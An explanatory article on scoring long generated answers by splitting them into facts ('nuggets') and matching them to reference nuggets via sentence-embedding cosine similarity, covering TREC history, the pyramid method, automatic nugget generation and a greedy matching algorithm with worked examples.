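# Scoring generated answers by matching their facts to reference facts with sentence embeddings

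## Scoring an answer by the facts it contains

Fact-based scoring grades long written answers to questions. Someone lists the facts that a good answer should contain, software splits the answer being graded into facts, and the score depends on how many facts the two lists share. Question-answering researchers call such a fact a nugget, which is a statement small enough that a judge can say yes or no to whether a text contains it. The nuggets on the expected list, usually written by people, are reference nuggets, and those extracted from the system's answer are answer nuggets. The hard part is deciding when two nuggets state the same thing. People do this by reading them, while one automatic method turns each nugget into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and counts two nuggets as a match when their embeddings are similar enough.

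Take an invented example. The question is "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", and the reference list has five nuggets:

- R1: Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn.
- R2: Shorter days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll.
- R3: Carotenoids make leaves yellow and orange.
- R4: Anthocyanins make leaves red.
- R5: Carotenoids are present all summer.

A system answers the question, and its answer splits into six:

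- A1: The green pigment disappears from leaves in the fall.
- A2: Longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll.
- A3: Carotenoids give leaves yellow and orange colours.
- A4: Anthocyanins turn leaves red.
- A5: A corky layer forms at the base of the leaf stalk.
- A6: Oak leaves often turn brown.

A reader who matches by meaning finds three pairs: A1 with R1 (chlorophyll is the green pigment), A3 with R3, and A4 with R4. A2 is false and contradicts R2. A5 and A6 are true but aren't on the reference list, and the answer doesn't mention R5.

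### Why strings and shared words are not enough

Exact match, the usual test for short answers, checks whether an expected string appears in the response. For "Where was Franz Kafka born?", that string is "Prague". The leaf question has no such string. A search of the answer for the wording of R1 could find nothing, even though the answer contains that fact.

Word-overlap scores are more forgiving because they give partial credit for shared words, but they are still wrong on the leaf example. A2 contains six of R2's seven words but states the opposite. A1 states the same fact as R1, though they share only the word "in". *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) reports that string and overlap measures systematically mark correct paraphrases wrong and give credit to wrong answers that look similar. *ENGRAM* (2025), which presents a memory system for conversational agents, gives the example of two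 sentences that put Fiona's birth in March and in February. They overlap heavily despite the wrong month, so *ENGRAM* treats overlap as a supplement to its measure of correctness.

The problem is worse for whole paragraphs, because any two paragraphs of English share many words. Researchers have most often scored long answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested it on ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Repeating the question many times, or using the answer to a random training question, could score higher than a published system. For a question about shielding electronics, the human-written answer scored 18.6 and an unrelated text about "fast lanes" scored 19.4. The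 paper's own system also scored higher than the human-written answers, but people who compared the two side by side preferred the human-written ones by 68% to 14% in one setting and 72% to 17% in another.

How poorly overlap scores perform depends on the kind of question. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate about 2,000 answers by seven language models from 2023 and 2024 for correctness and informativeness. They computed the Spearman correlation between those ratings and automatic scores (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation). On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlation for ROUGE-L ran from −0.14 to 0.29, depending on which model wrote the answers. On WikiEval, where the questions are factual and the answers closed, it ran from 0.44 to 0.75. Exact match did fairly well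 on a third set, ASQA, because ASQA supplies short strings to look for.

The same study included BERTScore, which compares texts through learned vectors instead of literal words. Much like ROUGE-L, it did decently on WikiEval and poorly on the other two. Better vectors alone may not be enough to make comparing whole answers reliable. Even if they were, a developer couldn't tell from a single score which facts an answer contained.

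### Comparing two facts by their embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a sentence, after training that teaches it to place sentences of similar meaning close together. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers, usually hundreds. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

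$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths, so only their directions matter. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

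Take three made-up two-dimensional vectors, $u=(4,3)$, $v=(3,4)$ and $w=(0,2)$. The dot product $u\cdot v$ is $4\times3+3\times4=24$ and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine is $24/25=0.96$, an angle of about 16 degrees. For $u$ and $w$, the dot product is 6 and the lengths are 5 and 2, so the cosine is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. The evaluator sets a threshold, θ, and counts a pair as a match only if its cosine is at least θ. With θ at 0.8, $u$ and $v$ could match, but $u$ and $w$ could not.

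The matches give three scores. Nugget recall is the share of reference nuggets that the answer covers. Nugget precision is the share of answer nuggets that match a reference nugget, so A5 and A6 lower it even though they are true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Much research uses the word "precision" differently. *LongRecall* (2025) notes that most methods that break long text into simple statements then check whether those statements are factually accurate, which it calls factual precision. It focuses instead on recall, which is whether the text captures all the relevant facts.

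### Two steps by hand: TREC 2003

Grading by nuggets comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. TREC's question answering track began in 1999 with factoid questions, which have one short answer. By 2003, according to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track*, the main task had factoid, list and definition questions, each type with its own evaluation. A response to a definition question, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", can contain some of the right facts and lack others, so it can't be marked simply as right or wrong.

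NIST had already tested a scoring method in a pilot with 25 questions and eight system runs, described in Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003). Two assessors judged every response. They first gave overall marks out of ten for content and organization, but their marks ranked the systems in noticeably different orders, largely because they understood "organization" differently. They then judged the responses using lists of nuggets, and their rankings differed only in the order of two systems with almost equal scores.

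TREC adopted the nugget procedure for 2003 and kept it the next year. Voorhees, in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, lays out its two steps:

1. The assessor reads the answer strings from all the systems in one list and, with the help of earlier searches, writes down the nuggets about the subject. Some of them the assessor marks as vital, meaning that a good response must include them. The others are welcome but not necessary.
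2. The assessor goes through each system's response and marks which nuggets appear in it. The match is one of concepts, whatever the wording on either side, and a nugget counts at most once per response, however often the response repeats it.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", one assessor in the pilot listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: his acting, his accident and his treatment. A response that covered his acting and accident but not his treatment got a recall of 2/3.

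Computing precision requires counting all the facts in a response, which assessors in an early trial found unworkable. Voorhees asked, for example, how many concepts there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". TREC penalized long responses instead of computing true precision.

### Weighting facts: the pyramid method

A list that one person draws up depends on what that person thinks is important. Summarization researchers had run into the same problem. In the Document Understanding Conference, NIST's counterpart to TREC for summaries, judges compared each new summary with a single model summary written by a person. With this method, summaries by people could score as low as 0.1 and summaries by machines as high as 0.5.

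Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the pyramid method in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004). Several people summarize the same documents, and annotators identify content units in these reference summaries. A content unit is a piece of meaning, no bigger than a clause, that can recur in different words. Its weight is the number of reference summaries that state it. In one example about the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries mentioned the accusation against two Libyans, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so that unit has a weight of 3. When sorted by weight, the units form a pyramid, with a few at the top that every writer included and many at the bottom that only one did.

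The score of a new summary is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4 and four of weight 3. The highest total for four units is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with units of weight 4, 3 and 3, plus one that is not in the pyramid and weighs 0, scores 10/14, or about 0.71. The number of distinct units keeps growing as more people write summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 across four 100-word summaries and about 60 across ten.

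Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, applied the weighting to question answering, where the split into vital and non-vital nuggets was producing many zero scores. For a 2005 question about the F16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first ones came out in 1974, so any response without that date scored zero. The median system score was zero on 41 of the 64 questions from 2004. Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine more people which nuggets they considered vital and weighted each nugget by the number who considered it vital. With seven or more assessors, the number of questions with a zero median fell from 41 to 23.

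### The first automatic matchers

A person still had to check every response against the list, so developers had to either wait for the next yearly round of TREC or do the marking themselves. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005) introduced Pourpre, the first publicly available tool to automate the marking, and then analysed it at length in *Methods for Automatically Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

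Pourpre scores each nugget by counting the words it shares with each passage of the response, then dividing the highest count by the number of words in the nugget. If the nugget is "A B C D" and the response consists of the passages "A", "B C D", "D" and "A D", the match score is 3/4, from the passage "B C D". The "A" in other passages doesn't raise the score, because all the matched words have to come from one passage. Recall is the average match score over the vital nuggets.

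Although crude, Pourpre ranked systems much as the human assessors did. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two methods put the systems in the same order and about 0 for random orders, was 0.89 against the official ranking for 2003, 0.83 for 2004 and 0.71 for 2005. ROUGE, with all the nuggets combined into one reference text, reached 0.82, 0.79 and 0.67. Lin and Demner-Fushman then kept Pourpre's nugget-by-nugget scoring but used ROUGE for the matching, and the correlations were about as high as Pourpre's, in some cases slightly higher. Pourpre's advantage over ROUGE therefore came mostly from scoring the facts one at a time, together with the rest of TREC's scoring scheme, and very little from how it counted words.

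Word counting worked because nearly all systems of the time copied sentences out of news articles, and the nuggets often used the same words. It failed when someone wrote an answer in their own words. In 2005, human assessors gave their highest score to a run by a trained librarian, who had summarized the documents instead of quoting them, but Pourpre scored it poorly. Two of Lin and Demner-Fushman's examples show the difficulty with single facts. One nugget is "Elizabeth Dole's Press Secretary", and a response calls Ari Fleischer a spokesman for Elizabeth Dole. Another is "tropical capsaicin relieves pain of shingles" (the assessor's slip for "topical"), and a response says that an epilepsy drug relieves the pain. In the words quoted, each pair shares half the nugget's words, but only the first pair means more or less the same thing, since capsaicin is not an epilepsy drug.

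*Nuggeteer* (Marton and Radul, 2006) was designed to make a yes-or-no decision on each nugget, as an assessor does, so that a developer could see which nuggets a change to the system gained or lost. It also works from shared words and short word sequences, giving rare words more weight, and accepts a nugget when the total passes a threshold. If a human assessor has already judged an identical response, the program uses that judgement. Its τ values for the three years were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.86. Marton and Radul warned against reading much into the lead over Pourpre, since they had picked the best threshold on the same data. Nuggeteer was less dependable on individual decisions than those rankings suggest. Under its default settings, its agreement with the assessors on whether a response contained a nugget, measured as F1, was 0.66 for 2003, 0.70 for 2004 and 0.86 for 2005.

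In summarization, meanwhile, scorers moved from matching words to comparing vectors. *Automated Pyramid Summarization Evaluation* (Gao, Sun and Passonneau, 2019) describes two earlier automatic pyramid scorers. One from 2005 counted shared words. It ranked systems accurately on average but gave much lower scores than human scorers did. A 2013 successor compared phrases by the cosine similarity of their vectors and did much better. The paper's own tool, PyrEval, splits summaries into clause-like segments, turns each into a vector and uses cosine similarity to group the reference summaries' segments into content units.

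### Why nuggets came back

Interest in nuggets revived with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) see RAG as posing the same problem as the earlier definition questions, since a good answer has to combine facts from different documents. They used the RAG track of TREC 2024, which had 301 queries from Bing's search logs that call for many-sided answers and limited each answer to 400 words. Their framework, AutoNuggetizer, uses a language model to carry out both steps of the 2003 method.

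Pourpre's word counting was a reasonable shortcut when systems quoted their sources. Language models write their own sentences, as the librarian did, and Pradeep and colleagues stress that an answer can contain a nugget without sharing a single word with it. A matcher for these answers needs another way to compare meaning.

Nuggets are now used well beyond TREC. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls nugget-based methods the standard for measuring the relevance of long responses, and builds a system that uses nuggets to guide the text it generates. According to *NuggetIndex* (2026), nuggets are also practical because once the reference nuggets exist, a language model can mark new answers against them, and nobody has to annotate each response by hand.

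Most of these evaluations follow TREC and compare a list of nuggets with the full text of an answer. Methods that match by embeddings usually split the answer as well, so that they compare one short statement with another. Splitting also gives a count of the facts in the answer, which TREC's assessors could not produce, though the count is only as accurate as the splitting.

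## Writing the reference facts and splitting the answer into facts

The same list of reference facts is used for every answer to a question, while a language model usually splits each new answer into facts. The two lists therefore have different authors and are based on different texts. A matcher that compares them pair by pair works well only if the facts in both lists are about the same size and have a similar form.

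### Where the reference nuggets come from

The quickest way to get a list of reference facts is to split one good answer into facts. *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?* (Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman, 2025) did this with 40 reference answers from a TREC track on health questions. The researchers went through each answer sentence by sentence, and at least two reviewers checked every fact. The drawback is that a single answer doesn't cover every good way to answer the question. If it gives surgery as a treatment without naming an operation, a system that names particular operations gets no credit for them. Bartles and colleagues expect this to lower scores without changing how systems rank, which holds only if the systems go into such detail about equally often.

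Working from relevant documents gives a broader list but takes longer. In the fully manual part of TREC 2024's RAG track, NIST assessors wrote up to 20 nuggets per question from documents they had found relevant. According to Pradeep and colleagues, this took about two and a half hours per question. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes the extra steps needed for a track in which systems write reports from news in four languages. Assessors marked each useful piece of information where they first found it and restated it in English, so that colleagues who couldn't read the original could use it. They then decided which broad questions a good report should answer and turned the facts relevant to each into short questions with answers.

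Assessors can also draw on the systems' answers, as they did at TREC in 2003. In the pilot, Voorhees also gave them a one- or two-paragraph definition written by the person who had set the question. Pooling the answers catches facts that no single writer would think of, but the list won't include other good facts that newer systems produce.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) uses system answers to jog an expert's memory. The expert reads them in random order with the systems' names removed, and highlights or notes what matters. After that, a language model rewrites each note as a self-contained nugget in a standard form. The expert goes first because people who see a machine's proposal first tend to accept it. The tool also shows which passages in the answers a draft nugget would match. A nugget that is too specific matches no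 passages, and one that is too generic gives every good system credit.

### Splitting sentences into nuggets

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be impossible to split further without losing meaning, detailed enough to stay faithful to the original, verifiable, and understandable without the surrounding sentences. The first requirement favours shorter claims, while the need for detail and independence from context favours longer ones. Most splitting rules are compromises between the two.

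Suppose the answer about autumn leaves reads: "The green pigment disappears from leaves in the fall, because longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll. Carotenoids give leaves yellow and orange colours, and anthocyanins turn them red. A corky layer forms at the base of the leaf stalk. Oak leaves often turn brown." These four sentences split into six nuggets, A1 to A6.

Clauses joined by "and" become separate nuggets, so one sentence produces both A3 and A4. Bartles and colleagues treat lists the same way. One of their answers names four effects of a mutation in the gene runx2: bone deformities, less height than expected, extra teeth and other dental problems. They split this answer into four nuggets, each repeating the subject. Under that rule, A3 should also become two nuggets, one for yellow and one for orange.

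Each condition or comparison has to stay in a single fact. "If the autumn is dry, leaves fall early" doesn't imply that leaves fall early. Causal links are easier to lose. The "because" in the sample answer is missing from both A1 and A2, so if the link between them matters, it needs its own nugget.

Pronouns need to be replaced with the nouns they refer to, so "them" in the second sentence becomes "leaves" in A4. The embedding model cannot tell that chlorophyll is the subject of a nugget that says only "It breaks down in autumn". According to *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), some tools split the text first and fill in the missing names afterwards, while others, including *TriQua*'s own splitter, do both in one step. *TriQua*'s splitter gives the language model the user's question, if there is one, and for long texts the preceding chunk, so that the model can work out what a pronoun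 refers to.

Dates and other qualifiers are harder to handle. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." The tool VeriScore keeps it as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. RefChecker splits it into three claims, one of which is that France has a population of 64.5 million, with no date. *TriQua* keeps the population as the core fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as qualifiers, which it scores separately.

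### The forms a nugget can take

The same fact can be listed in several forms. The table shows four forms of R2, one of which is a span copied from an invented source passage.

| Form | R2 in that form | Difficulty when matching by embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Shorter days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll. | Writers word the same fact differently |
| Copied span | "as the days get shorter, it starts to break down" | Pronouns and stray words come along with the fact |
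| Predicate with subject and object | Trigger (shorter days, chlorophyll breakdown) | It doesn't read like the sentences in an answer |
| Question with its answer | What triggers the breakdown of chlorophyll? Shorter days. | The answer being graded contains statements, not questions |

Facts are usually short sentences or phrases. Pradeep and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to write nuggets of 1 to 12 words. Its nuggets averaged about 7 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and those that assessors wrote unaided averaged 8.5.

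Anyone can trace a copied span to its source with a text search. Predicates make wording uniform because Bartles and colleagues mapped all of theirs to a fixed list, so different verbs for the same relation become the same predicate. But the language models they tested wrote ordinary phrases. In their published example, the human nugget is "Cause (runx2 mutation, extra teeth)" and the model's is "Runx2 mutation can lead to extra teeth". The two nuggets state the same fact, but their different forms can lower their similarity.

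Writing nuggets as questions with answers separates what the reader wants to know from the answers that would satisfy them. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Statue of Liberty's height, which one document puts at 305 feet and another at 93 metres. These would be two nuggets if written as statements, but a single question can list both as acceptable answers. The nugget can also specify whether a response must give one answer or all of them. This format works well when a person or a language model looks for the answer in the full text. For comparing embeddings, it is safer to turn each question and its answer back into a statement.

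### Why there is no single right grain

In *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) show that calling a fact "atomic" does little to define where one fact ends and the next begins. For example, "The dog was brown and very tall" could be one fact or two. They annotated 13 German administrative documents by hand, using guidelines that covered pronouns, conditions and conjunctions. Two people independently annotated three of these documents. Seven language models from the GPT, Llama and Mistral families split 800 documents into facts under the same guidelines.

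Even after several rounds of work on the guidelines, agreement varied widely between two people, between two models, and between a person and a model. Annotators differed most over how finely to split conjunctions and conditions, and over whether to repeat a name or condition in every fact that depends on it. The models also merged separate facts and dropped conditions. Three documents is a small sample for comparing people, and some of the disagreement may come from the matcher, because Schmidt and colleagues measured agreement by matching facts through their embeddings. Still, it is hard to avoid the trade-off they describe between keeping facts simple and making each one understandable on its own, which takes more words.

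A larger comparison comes from TREC iKAT 2024, a track for conversational search assistants that take account of the user's personal details. In *Conversational Gold*, Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues (2025) had both people and GPT-4o copy nuggets from the same relevant passages for 79 turns of conversation. NIST's assessors copied 2,279 nuggets, averaging about 32 words, and GPT-4o copied 6,680, averaging about 14. GPT-4o therefore copied only about a quarter more text (roughly 91,000 words against 74,000) but split it into almost three times as many nuggets. Of these, 144 were identical to a human nugget and another 4,189 overlapped with one, though 1,746 of the overlaps were only a word or two.

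The choice of list affected how the systems ranked. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues ranked the participating systems using the human lists and again using the GPT-4o lists, and the two rankings correlated at τ = 0.731 for recall and 0.649 for precision. Broadly the same systems would rank as strong or weak with either set of lists, but many pairs of systems would change places.

Even when one model does all the splitting, reference facts and answer facts can differ in how much information each contains, because they come from different prompts. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract reference nuggets from source documents and, with another method, to split answers into facts. Questions with a single answer averaged 12 reference nuggets and 22 facts per answer, while open-ended questions averaged 24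 and 29. They attribute the difference to nuggets often containing several of the smaller facts. Unequal list lengths also limit the highest possible F1.

In the leaf example, three of the six answer nuggets match, so precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/5. Suppose the splitter divides A3 into a nugget about yellow and a nugget about orange, while R3 still mentions both colours. If each nugget can take part in only one match, one half of A3 is left over and precision drops to 3/7. If R3 is split as well, there are four matches, so precision is 4/7 and recall is 4/6. The answer is the same in every case. Neither way of splitting is wrong, but scores from the two can't be compared, and splitting only one of the lists penalizes the answer unfairly.

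Splitting also affects measures that check facts against a trusted source. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) found that FActScore, the share of a text's facts that a source supports, changes with the splitting method. Mistakes in splitting count against the model that wrote the text. The effect isn't always large. Liu and colleagues compared *TriQua*, VeriScore and RefChecker on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. With their main language model, all three had correlations of between 0.88 and 0.89 with human factuality scores, though they handle dates and qualifiers differently.

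### Removing duplicates

Lists drawn from many documents contain repeated facts, and a fact that appears three times counts three times. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues give the example of two nuggets about snake plants, that they survive infrequent watering and that they tolerate drought well. To remove such repeats, they used an entailment model, a classifier that decides whether one text follows from another, and deleted any nugget that another nugget implied. Software has to apply this rule one nugget at a time, because otherwise it would delete both nuggets when they imply each other.

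The rule cut the human list from 2,279 nuggets to 1,201. The ranking of systems by recall stayed much the same (τ = 0.848 between the full and the shortened list), but the ranking by precision changed considerably (τ = 0.591). On turns that didn't involve the user's personal details, average precision fell from 0.434 with the full list to 0.081 with the shortened one.

That is more than removing true duplicates should cause, probably because the rule also deletes a short, general nugget whenever a longer one implies it. In this evaluation, an answer nugget matched only if it implied a reference nugget, and a short answer nugget seldom implies a long reference one. The deletions therefore removed many of the nuggets that were easiest to match. Merging only nuggets that imply each other would avoid this.

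Answers repeat facts too, especially when they end with a summary. If the leaf answer repeated at the end that anthocyanins turn leaves red, it would have seven nuggets. Precision would be 3/7 if each reference nugget can match only once and 4/7 if it can match repeatedly, so the repetition would either lower precision or raise it. Splitting can also create repeats that aren't in the text. Liu and colleagues describe a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their tool attaches the club to each trophy, which gives four units for three pieces of information, so the tool counts repeated units only once.

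### Vital and okay nuggets

The split between vital nuggets and non-vital ones, which recent tracks call "okay", began as a way to keep some facts from affecting the score. Voorhees treated the non-vital nuggets as "don't care" items, and a system lost marks for missing a vital fact or including material that wasn't on the list. An evaluator who matches by embeddings can do much the same by computing recall over only the vital nuggets and excluding answer nuggets that match an okay nugget from the precision count.

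If R1, R3 and R4 are vital in the leaf example and R2 and R5 are okay, the answer's recall rises from 3/5 to 3/3, even though it gets R2 backwards. Dietz's "avoid" label would deal with this. Experts can mark a nugget "avoid", as well as "must have" or "should have", and an answer loses marks for including a nugget marked "avoid". "Longer days trigger the breakdown of chlorophyll" could be given this label, and A2 would match it.

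People are somewhat stricter than models about what counts as vital. For the questions Pradeep and colleagues compared, about 60% of the nuggets on lists that assessors wrote or edited were vital, against 66% to 70% on GPT-4o's own lists. The lists contained different nuggets, so the gap isn't purely a difference in judgement.

The facts in an answer can have labels too. Wanner and colleagues (2025) have a model mark each one as vital, okay or less important. In their example, the question is how many planets the solar system has, and an answer that lists all the planets but never says "eight" scores almost as well on ordinary precision and recall as one that does. When they falsified the key fact in an answer, FActScore fell by only about 5% to 7%.

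### Building reference lists automatically

Pradeep and colleagues' AutoNuggetizer has GPT-4o read the relevant documents and keep updating a list of up to 30 nuggets. GPT-4o then labels each nugget as vital or okay, and the software keeps the top 20. In a variant, assessors edited a draft of 30 unlabelled nuggets, which took about an hour per question, well under half the time of writing a list from scratch. Pradeep and colleagues take the hour as a sign that assessors weren't just approving the draft, but accept that it may have influenced the assessors' choices. Dietz's order of work is meant to avoid that risk.

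*DoGMaTiQ* produces question-and-answer nuggets without any human editing:

1. A language model summarizes each relevant document and writes one to six questions with answers from the summary.
2. An embedding model finds pairs of questions with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and a language model confirms which of them really ask the same thing. The embeddings save work, since 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs.
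3. The software groups the confirmed pairs. A language model picks one wording for each group, removes implausible answers and decides whether a response needs one answer or all of them.
4. A classifier trained on human-written nuggets ranks what is left by 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the request, and the top 20 become the reference list.

Li and colleagues ranked 59 RAGTIME runs by recall, using the same automatic matcher with *DoGMaTiQ*'s lists and with human-written ones. The two rankings correlated at τ = 0.734. Picking 20 of the same candidates at random lowered the correlation to 0.591, so the final selection matters a good deal. In the official ranking, people both wrote the lists and did the matching. The ranking from *DoGMaTiQ*'s lists correlated with it at 0.505, and the ranking from human-written lists with automatic matching correlated with it at 0.578. Most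 of the disagreement with the official ranking therefore seems to come from automating the matching, not the list. Scores on individual questions varied much more than these overall rankings suggest.

The model that writes the list should not also write the answers. When a Llama model replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *DoGMaTiQ*, the correlation with the human lists fell from 0.734 to 0.319. Li and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the inflated scores of ten runs from a report writer that also used Llama to generate nuggets.

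Lists can also be too long or too easy. RAGTIME's trial round automatically turned passages highlighted by assessors into nuggets, producing 146 questions per request. In the main round, assessors wrote an average of 16. *Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to produce short lists that still distinguish between good systems. The software compares a better answer with a worse one and writes a question that only the better one handles well. It takes at most one new question from each pair and stops at 20. Starting from the strongest answers worked better than starting from random ones. Yet a model given the query but no answers or documents did surprisingly well on two of the three test collections. Dietz and colleagues suspect that those collections are too easy for modern models.

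### Keeping the two lists alike

For matching by embeddings, these rules keep the reference list and the answer list at the same grain and in the same form:

1. Write one guideline with worked examples of lists, conditions and dates. Give it to the people who write the reference nuggets, and use it as the prompt for the model that splits the answers.
2. Make every nugget a short, plain sentence. Rewrite copied spans, predicates and question-and-answer pairs before computing embeddings.
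3. Name the subject in every nugget, and show the splitter the question so that it can replace pronouns.
4. Treat conjunctions the same way on both lists. If R3 keeps yellow and orange together, so should A3.
5. Keep negations, conditions, dates and quantities with the facts they modify.
6. Merge two nuggets on the same list only when each implies the other, and do this for both lists.
7. Before scoring any system, run the answer splitter on the text that the reference nuggets came from. If its nuggets are much shorter or more numerous than the reference ones, revise the guideline and split both again.

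## Matching the two lists by embedding similarity

Once both lists consist of short sentences of about the same size, software can match them in four steps:

1. Compute an embedding for every nugget on both lists.
2. Fill a table with the cosine similarity of every answer nugget to every reference nugget.
3. Drop the pairs whose similarity is below the threshold θ.
4. Choose the matches from the pairs that are left.

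A nugget can be similar enough to match more than one nugget on the other list, so there are several rules for choosing the matches. Different rules can produce different numbers of matches from the same table, which gives the same answer different scores.

### The similarity table

The table has a row for each answer nugget and a column for each reference nugget, so the leaf example has six rows, five columns and 30 similarities. The values are invented for illustration. A dash stands for any value below 0.50.

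| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.55 | – | – | – | – |
| A2 | 0.72 | 0.95 | – | – | – |
| A3 | – | – | 0.92 | – | – |
| A4 | – | – | – | 0.90 | – |
| A5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| A6 | – | – | – | – | – |

The highest value belongs to A2 and R2, which contradict each other, while A1 and R1, which state the same fact, reach only 0.55.

Filling such a table takes a few lines of code. *Semantic Textual Similarity*, a page in the manual for the Python sentence-embedding library Sentence Transformers, does it for two lists of three sentences with a small model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. "The new movie is awesome" and "The new movie is so great" have a similarity of 0.89. The next highest of the nine values is 0.28, for a cat sitting outside and a dog playing in a garden, and four values are slightly below zero. Any threshold between 0.28 and 0.89 would therefore pick out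 only the movie pair. Nuggets about a single question are harder to separate, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

The embedding model processes each nugget once, however long the other list is. Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) contrast this with models that process two texts together and need a separate pass for every pair (*Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations*). The leaf example takes 11 passes with embeddings and would take 30 with a model that processes pairs. With 20 reference nuggets and 30 answer nuggets, the numbers are 50 and 600. An evaluator can also store the reference embeddings and reuse them for every system.

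The similarities themselves are cheap to compute. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine is simply the dot product, and one matrix multiplication fills the whole table:

$$S = A R^{\top}$$

Each row of $A$ is the embedding of an answer nugget, each row of $R$ is the embedding of a reference nugget, and $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of answer nugget $i$ to reference nugget $j$.

### The greedy one-to-one rule

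Bartles and colleagues used a matching rule to compare nuggets written by language models with nuggets written by people. The rule works just as well when one of the lists comes from an answer being graded. It sorts all the pairs from most to least similar, then accepts each pair in turn if neither nugget already has a partner. Programmers call this rule greedy because it takes the best available pair at each step and never changes an earlier match.

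```
function greedy_match(answer_nuggets, reference_nuggets, θ):
    candidates = empty list
    for each answer nugget a:
        for each reference nugget r:
            s = cosine(embedding of a, embedding of r)
            if s ≥ θ:
                add (s, a, r) to candidates

    sort candidates by s, highest first

    matches = empty list
    for each (s, a, r) in candidates:
        if a has no partner and r has no partner:
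            add (a, r) to matches
            mark a and r as having a partner

    return matches
```

Take θ = 0.7, which Bartles and colleagues chose after comparing ten sets of nuggets by hand. Four pairs in the leaf example reach it. The program goes through them as follows:

- A2 and R2 (0.95): both are free, so it accepts the pair.
- A3 and R3 (0.92): both are free, so it accepts the pair.
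- A4 and R4 (0.90): both are free, so it accepts the pair.
- A2 and R1 (0.72): A2 already has a partner, so it rejects the pair.

The pair A1 and R1, with a similarity of 0.55, is not on the list of candidates. The program finds three matches, the same number as a reader who matches by meaning, but only because its false match of A2 with R2 makes up for the missed match of A1 with R1.

Pairs with exactly the same similarity need a fixed order, such as the order of the nuggets on the lists, or the program may give different results on different runs. Exact ties are most likely when a list contains the same sentence twice.

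### When the greedy rule misses a match

Bartles and colleagues describe their procedure as maximizing global similarity. It often does, but it can't guarantee it. Suppose an answer has two nuggets, x1 and x2, the reference list has two, y1 and y2, and the similarities are:

| | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| x2 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With θ at 0.7, the greedy rule matches x1 with y1 at 0.90. Each nugget can be matched only once, so the only pair left is x2 with y2, which is below the threshold, and the result is one match. Pairing x1 with y2 and x2 with y1 would have given two matches, at 0.85 and 0.84. This can happen when x1 is worded so generally that it resembles both reference nuggets, while x2 resembles only one of them.

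Wullschleger and colleagues describe another greedy method, which goes through one list item by item and gives each item its best partner on the other list. If it only considers partners that are still free, its result can depend on the order of the items. In the table above, starting with x1 gives only one match, while starting with x2 gives two because x2 takes y1 and leaves y2 for x1. Sorting the whole table first avoids this, so the order of the facts in an answer doesn't affect the result unless there are ties.

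The greedy rule always finds at least half of the largest possible number of matches. Suppose we have a largest possible set of one-to-one matches, all at or above θ. As the greedy rule goes down the list, it either accepts each pair in this set or rejects it because one of the two nuggets already has a partner. Every pair in the set therefore shares a nugget with an accepted match. An accepted match contains only two nuggets, and each belongs to at most one pair in the set, so the set can have at most twice as many pairs as the greedy rule accepts. The example with x1 and x2 reaches this limit, with one match found out of a possible two.

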